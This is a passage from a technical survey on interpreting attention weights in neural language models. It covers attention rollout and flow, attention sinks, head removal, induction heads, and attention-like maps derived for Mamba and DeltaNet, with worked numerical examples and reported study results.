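Tutek and Šnajder, Chrysostomou and Aletras, and Hu and colleagues tested their methods only on text classification, while Mohankumar and colleagues also tested theirs on other tasks. Wen and colleagues' sharper weights were less reliable outside classification. They kept or improved the correlation in 59 of 63 classification settings, but in only 20 of 27 for question answering and 6 of 9 for inference. That test also concerned hidden states, not words.

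Reducing contextualisation may be harder in question answering because the model needs it. For example, given the text "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the kitchen" and the question "Where is Sandra?", the model has to attend to the state at "kitchen". It can pick out that state only if the state also contains something about Sandra. An encoder that kept each word separate would lose the link between person and place, which probably explains why the models without mixing did so much worse on questions in Jain and Wallace's experiments. The weight on "kitchen" is therefore a weight on "kitchen" in a sentence about Sandra, which a heatmap that shades one word can't show.

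In translation, researchers have instead added a separate source of alignments. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, describes models with an extra set of attention weights for alignment, and others that generate an alignment together with the translation. Variational attention, a 2018 alternative to soft attention, can also infer an alignment from both the source sentence and its translation. Such methods can give users more accurate word pairs, for example to carry formatting from one language to the other. But, as with human alignments, a correct pair doesn't prove that the model relied on that source word alone.

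## Attention weights in Transformers and newer recurrent models

The BiLSTM classifiers had one layer of attention on top of a recurrent encoder. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer, which has no recurrent network and mixes information between words only through attention, over many layers. It therefore has no single set of attention weights to plot, and the weights in later layers apply to states in which earlier layers have already mixed information from different words.

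### Self-attention, heads and layers

In each layer, the Transformer computes three vectors from the state $x_i$ at every position: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Position $i$ scores every position $j$ by a dot product, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and averages the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

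Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. If the entries of the query and key are independent with a variance of 1, a dot product over 64 entries has a standard deviation of 8, so dividing by 8 stops the softmax from putting almost all the weight on one position. Bahdanau and colleagues used the same hidden state for scoring and averaging, but a Transformer has separate keys and values, so a position can get a large weight and still contribute very little.

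Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own learned tables. The layer combines their outputs with another table, $W_O$, and adds the result to $x_i$ through a residual connection. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In language models that predict the next token, a causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

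BERT, a widely used Transformer from 2018, has 144 attention heads. For a text of 50 tokens, each head produces 2,500 attention weights, which makes 360,000 in all. A BiLSTM classifier with a single attention layer produces 50 for the same text.

### Attention rollout

To find the weight on a word in a BiLSTM, one would need to know how much of each hidden state came from that word. In a Transformer, the attention weights in the layers below offer a rough estimate. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, used this to develop attention rollout. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $W$, whose row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to every position. Then it accounts for the residual connection by assuming that half of each new state comes from the old state at the same position:

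$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying these matrices from the top layer down to the first gives each input token's share of each final state.

Suppose a two-layer classifier reads "dull film" followed by CLS, a special token whose final state determines the label.

| Attention weights | To "dull" | To "film" | To CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from "dull" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
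| Layer 1, from "film" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, from CLS | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, from CLS | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A heatmap of the second layer would highlight "film". After the adjustment for the residual connection, the first-layer rows are (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and the second-layer row for CLS is (0.05, 0.40, 0.55). The share of "dull" is then

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 0.5 + 0.55 \times 0.1 = 0.305$$

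The share of "film" is 0.255, and the remaining 0.44 stays with CLS. Rollout ranks "dull" above "film" because half the content of the state at "film" had already come from "dull".

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest amount that could flow from each token to the final state. Each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, "dull" gets 0.55 and "film" gets 0.50.

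They tested both methods on a Transformer with six layers and eight heads per layer, which predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. The table gives rank correlations with two measures of importance, averaged over 2,000 sentences. Blank-out replaces one token at a time with an unknown-word marker, as Zhong and colleagues did.

| Weights | Blank-out, first layer | Blank-out, last layer | Gradients, last layer |
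|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Both methods did much better than raw attention in the last layer. But on blank-out, raw attention in the first layer, where the states have not yet mixed, did almost as well as rollout through all six layers. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, all three methods had correlations with gradients of 0.14 or less on 100 film-review sentences. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema had no measure of relevance for BERT that was independent of the network, and that they compared their methods only with raw attention.

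Rollout leaves out the feed-forward networks and the value vectors, so it can't show whether a token supported or opposed the answer. It also fixes the residual share at one half, and the ranking can depend on this choice. If nine-tenths of each state in the example came through the residual connection, "film" would get 0.090 and "dull" 0.036. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information on, not of how the hidden states change.

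In language models with a causal mask, rollout is also biased toward earlier tokens, because more positions can attend to them. Suppose every position divides its attention equally among the positions it can attend to. After two layers, rollout attributes 0.32 of the third token's state to the first token and 0.24 to the second. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias and recommended correcting for it.

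### Large weights on the first token

In large language models, the first token gets far more weight than the mask alone would produce. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average and 83% in one layer. That token is usually just a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call a position that receives this much attention an attention sink.

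One explanation for attention sinks is that a head sometimes has nothing useful to add, but its weights must still sum to 1. The head can put most of its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero, where even a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing to the output. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks help a model avoid over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the states at different positions too similar.

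Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found that sinks can also broadcast. A broadcasting sink has an ordinary value vector and sends nearly the same content to every position that attends to it, whereas an idle sink contributes very little. Both kinds appear as the same vertical stripe in an attention map. In DINOv2-G, a large image model, the idle sinks had values less than a fifth of the usual length and were mostly in the early and middle layers, while the broadcasting sinks were mostly in deeper layers.

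They then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the model's final states. Setting an idle sink's value to zero made little difference, as expected. But removing the attention to it was disruptive, probably because its weight then moves to other positions. If a sink has a weight of 0.9, erasing it and rescaling the other weights multiplies them by ten, so content that the head had almost excluded enters at full strength. An erasure test would therefore rank the sink as highly influential even though almost nothing from that position reached the output. These tests were on image models, so they don't show how common each kind of sink is in language models.

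Leaving the sink out of a heatmap can also mislead. Suppose a head gives 0.97 of its weight to the first token and 0.02 and 0.01 to two others. If a program drops the first column and rescales the rest, the heatmap shows weights of 0.67 and 0.33, so a nearly idle head appears to focus on one word.

### How the first token becomes a sink

In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the sink at the first position to the causal mask. The mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its attention output contains only its own value. They identified a circuit of two blocks that produces the sink from this structure without using the token's meaning.

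Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the idea by forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer, as the first token does. They then measured the share of all heads that gave the 16th token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. Each text had 64 tokens and no beginning marker.

| Model | First token, normal | 16th token, normal | 16th token, forced |
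|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.4% | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Forcing a token to attend only to itself created a strong attention sink in four of the five models. Giving the first token's key a different position code had little effect on the sink in those four. Mistral seems to depend more on the beginning marker. When the marker was at the first position, 98.3% of Mistral's heads had a sink there. When Kiya and colleagues moved the marker to position 16, the sink largely moved with it.

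They also tried texts made of one repeated token. All the values are the same in such a text, so averaging them changes nothing, even if attention is spread evenly. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position developed massive activations, which are a few extremely large entries in the hidden state that usually accompany sinks. Once a different token appeared, later positions did not develop them. This suggests that the lack of mixing causes massive activations, rather than self-attention as such, although the effect was weaker and less consistent in Mistral and Pythia.

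Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explained how this leads heads to attend to the first token:

1. Since the first token attends only to itself, attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This turns its state towards a particular direction.
2. An early feed-forward network strongly amplifies states in that direction, which creates the massive activations. In the seven models they examined, over 98% of the vocabulary had this effect in first position.
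3. Before the next attention layer, normalisation rescales the state to a standard length. The few huge entries now make up almost all of it, so every first token looks nearly the same.
4. The first token's key is therefore almost constant. In some heads, most queries lie closer to this key than to the others, and it gets the highest score.

Sun and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters from scratch to find out which steps are necessary. Adding a normalisation step reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Massive activations can therefore produce a sink but are not necessary for one. Head size had a larger effect. Cutting each head from 128 entries to 8 reduced the share to 4.1%, probably because a small head has too little room to separate the sink's key from the other keys.

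*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that hidden states reorganise about two or three layers before an attention sink appears. Changing the hidden states at that stage altered the sinks in later layers but did not affect attention in the current layer. In one model, Qwen2.5, the change also reduced the next layer's preference for the first position.

Newer models often include a gate that lets a head reduce its own output, which removes one reason to have a sink. Sun and colleagues found that gates computed for each head from the current state eliminated sinks with little effect on how well the model predicted text. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a smaller effect. An end-of-text marker inserted in the middle of the text usually remained the strongest sink in gated models, but its share of attention fell by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4. The findings may differ partly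 because of how sinks were measured, since a weight that falls from 0.6 to 0.15 is still large but would no longer count as a sink at a threshold of 0.3.

It is also unclear whether sinks are useful in themselves. Peng and colleagues found that models did better when the sink formed earlier in training, while Sun and colleagues suppressed sinks without making the model worse. Both findings could hold if gates serve the same function as sinks.

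### Removing heads

Researchers can also remove a whole head by setting its output to zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes how Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 with each of BERT's 144 heads and found that most contributed little. That year, Voita and colleagues trained gates that switched heads off in an English–Russian translation model. Removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15.

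A head can have a striking attention pattern even if the model can do without it. However, Voita and colleagues found that a head's average largest weight, which they used to measure how concentrated its attention was, agreed fairly well with their estimate of its importance. The main exception was an important head that attended to rare words with more spread-out weights. Concentrated attention is therefore a useful hint that a head matters, but an important head can lack it.

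Removing one head at a time can also underestimate its role, just as deleting one word can, because another head may perform the same function. Some researchers replace a head's output with its average over many texts instead of with zero, which is closer to what the later layers normally receive.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), with Olah among the authors, showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a head does two separate jobs. It decides where to read, and it decides what to copy from there. Writing the query, key and value as $W_Q x_i$, $W_K x_j$ and $W_V x_j$ gives

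$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt d}, \qquad \text{contribution}_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The matrix product $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines the attention weights, and $W_O W_V$ determines what each position adds to the output. Training can change either product without changing the other, and an attention heatmap shows only the result of $W_Q^\top W_K$.

Suppose two heads both give a weight of 0.9 to "Paris". One might copy the word and make the model more likely to write "Paris" next, while the other suppresses it so that the model doesn't repeat itself. Their heatmaps would be identical, so to tell the heads apart, a researcher has to look at what $W_O W_V$ does to the state at "Paris", or remove each head and observe the output.

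The separation is clearest in the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, which had at most two layers and no feed-forward networks. In a large model, the state $x_j$ can contain information from many tokens, and later layers can transform what the head copies.

### Induction heads

In those small models, they also found a case where attention patterns help to explain what a model does. An induction head continues sequences that have appeared before. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later contains "Ada" again. The model predicts "Lovelace" in three steps:

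1. In an earlier layer, a head at the first "Lovelace" attends to the token before it and copies "Ada" into the state there.
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head's query looks for a position whose preceding token was "Ada". The key at "Lovelace" matches because of what the first head copied.
3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" from that position, which raises its probability as the next token.

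The large weight on "Lovelace" correctly identifies the token that the induction head copies. But the head attends to that position because of "Ada", which the first head had put into the state. The induction head's heatmap doesn't show this, so a full explanation also has to include the first head.

Unlike a picture alone, this account predicts that the mechanism should also work on random tokens that appear twice in the same order, because it depends on repetition instead of meaning. It does, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used this to identify induction heads. In small models, removing these heads greatly reduced the model's ability to use earlier tokens to better predict later ones. For large models, the evidence was mostly that induction heads appeared at the same point in training as this ability.

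### Breaking a score into features

A method from 2025 describes a head's choice of position in more detail. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic wrote each state as a sum of features, which are learned directions that often correspond to a recognisable concept. If $x_i = \sum_a u_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b w_b$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

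$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_a \sum_b u_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, w_b$$

For the induction head, one pair might be "the current token is Ada" in the query and "the previous token was Ada" in the key. If this pair contributes 5 of the 6 points in a score, it is the main reason the score is high.

The sum is exact only if the features make up the whole state, and in practice they leave an error. A high score also doesn't guarantee a high weight, because the softmax weight depends on the scores at every other position too. To explain why a head gave "Lovelace" more weight than the first token, for example, a researcher has to break down both scores.

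### Attention-like maps from Mamba and DeltaNet

Many newer recurrent layers have no attention weights, but researchers can derive similar maps from their formulas. Mamba, a design from 2023, updates its state with factors that depend on the current input. With a state of one number, its central computation is

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t h_t$$

Replacing each earlier state with its own formula turns the output into a weighted sum of all the inputs so far:

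$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = c_t\, (a_{j+1} \cdots a_t)\, b_j$$

Suppose every $b$ and $c$ is 1, $a_2$ is 0.9 and $a_3$ is 0.1. At the third word, the weights are 0.09, 0.1 and 1, because the layer has almost cleared its memory. If $a_3$ were 0.9 instead, the weights would be 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

The same derivation doesn't work for an LSTM, whose gates depend on the previous hidden state and whose output passes through squashing functions. In Mamba, the factors depend only on the layer's inputs, so the weighted sum is exact once the factors are known. But changing a word also changes its factors, so the map has the same limitation as RETAIN's contributions.

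The map also covers only part of the layer. Before that part, Mamba mixes each position with the few before it, so $x_j$ already contains information from several words. After it, Mamba multiplies $y_t$ by a gate. A real layer also has thousands of channels, each with its own map.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived these maps in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. They tested them on image classifiers by masking pixels in order of their scores and measuring how accuracy changed. They reported results comparable to those for Transformers. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applied the same kind of map to Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model. The weight on the first token grew with depth and dominated nearly all the others in the final layers. Mamba has no softmax forcing its weights to sum to 1, so this pattern can't be directly explained by idle heads having to place their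 weight somewhere.

DeltaNet, which corrects what its memory returns for a key before storing a new value, gives maps with negative weights. Suppose it writes with a strength of 1, first with the key (1, 0) and then with (0.6, 0.8). If it reads with the query (0, 1), the second value gets a weight of 0.8. The first gets

$$0 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = -0.48$$

The query doesn't match the first key at all. The negative weight comes from the correction during the second write, which subtracted part of the first value. A heatmap that shows only the size of the weights would make the first word look relevant for the wrong reason.

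### Two applied tests with opposite results

Two 2026 studies checked attention maps by intervening on the models that produced them. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) tested a detector of fake speech. In this detector, six groups of handcrafted measurements, such as irregularities in the voice, attend to 13 layers of WavLM, a pretrained speech Transformer, so the weights apply to layers rather than to moments in the recording.

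Won removed one layer at a time from the attention step and compared the increase in errors with that layer's weight. For replayed recordings, the rank correlation was 0.62 (p = 0.03), so layers with more weight tended to matter more. For synthetic speech, it was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which gives no evidence of a relationship. The map of layer weights was stable across repeated samples of the recordings, with an average rank correlation of 0.99, so its stability did not indicate whether the weights reflected how much each layer mattered.

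A likely reason for the difference is that the detector can bypass attention, since its final decision also uses a plain average of all 13 layers. When Won removed the attention output, the error rate for replayed recordings rose from 2.00% to 2.76%. For synthetic speech it fell from 2.19% to 1.52%, so attention weights can't explain much about how the model detects synthetic speech. The correlations are also imprecise, because with only 13 points, a 95% interval around 0.62 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. In addition, neighbouring layers may make up for the one that is missing.

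In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) reached a more favourable verdict on attention weights as explanations. Their model predicts a hospital patient's next measurements by attending over the latest value and recent trend of each variable. In separate tests, they erased the three largest and the three smallest attention weights, rescaling the rest each time. On 37 intensive-care variables, erasing the largest raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, about 18 times the original error of 0.0023, while erasing the smallest changed it by only 0.00001.

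The model's design makes this result more likely. It has one layer of attention, and each key and value comes from a single variable, so the weight on blood oxygen applies only to blood oxygen data. Transformers and BiLSTMs mix information from different inputs, so a weight in those models doesn't correspond to a single input.

The test was fairly easy to pass. If the three smallest weights are close to zero, erasing them can change little. If the three largest add up to 0.8, erasing them multiplies the others by five, which could disrupt the prediction whatever those three variables contained. Joshi and Hauskrecht did not report a comparison with three randomly chosen variables or with a ranking by gradients, and they ran the test on one dataset. The effect varied widely between the variables being predicted. The error for blood oxygen saturation rose from 0.0015 to 0.1996, but the error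 for troponin I, a marker of heart damage, rose only from 0.064 to 0.076. The three largest weights mattered as a group, but the test didn't show whether the weights ranked the variables correctly.
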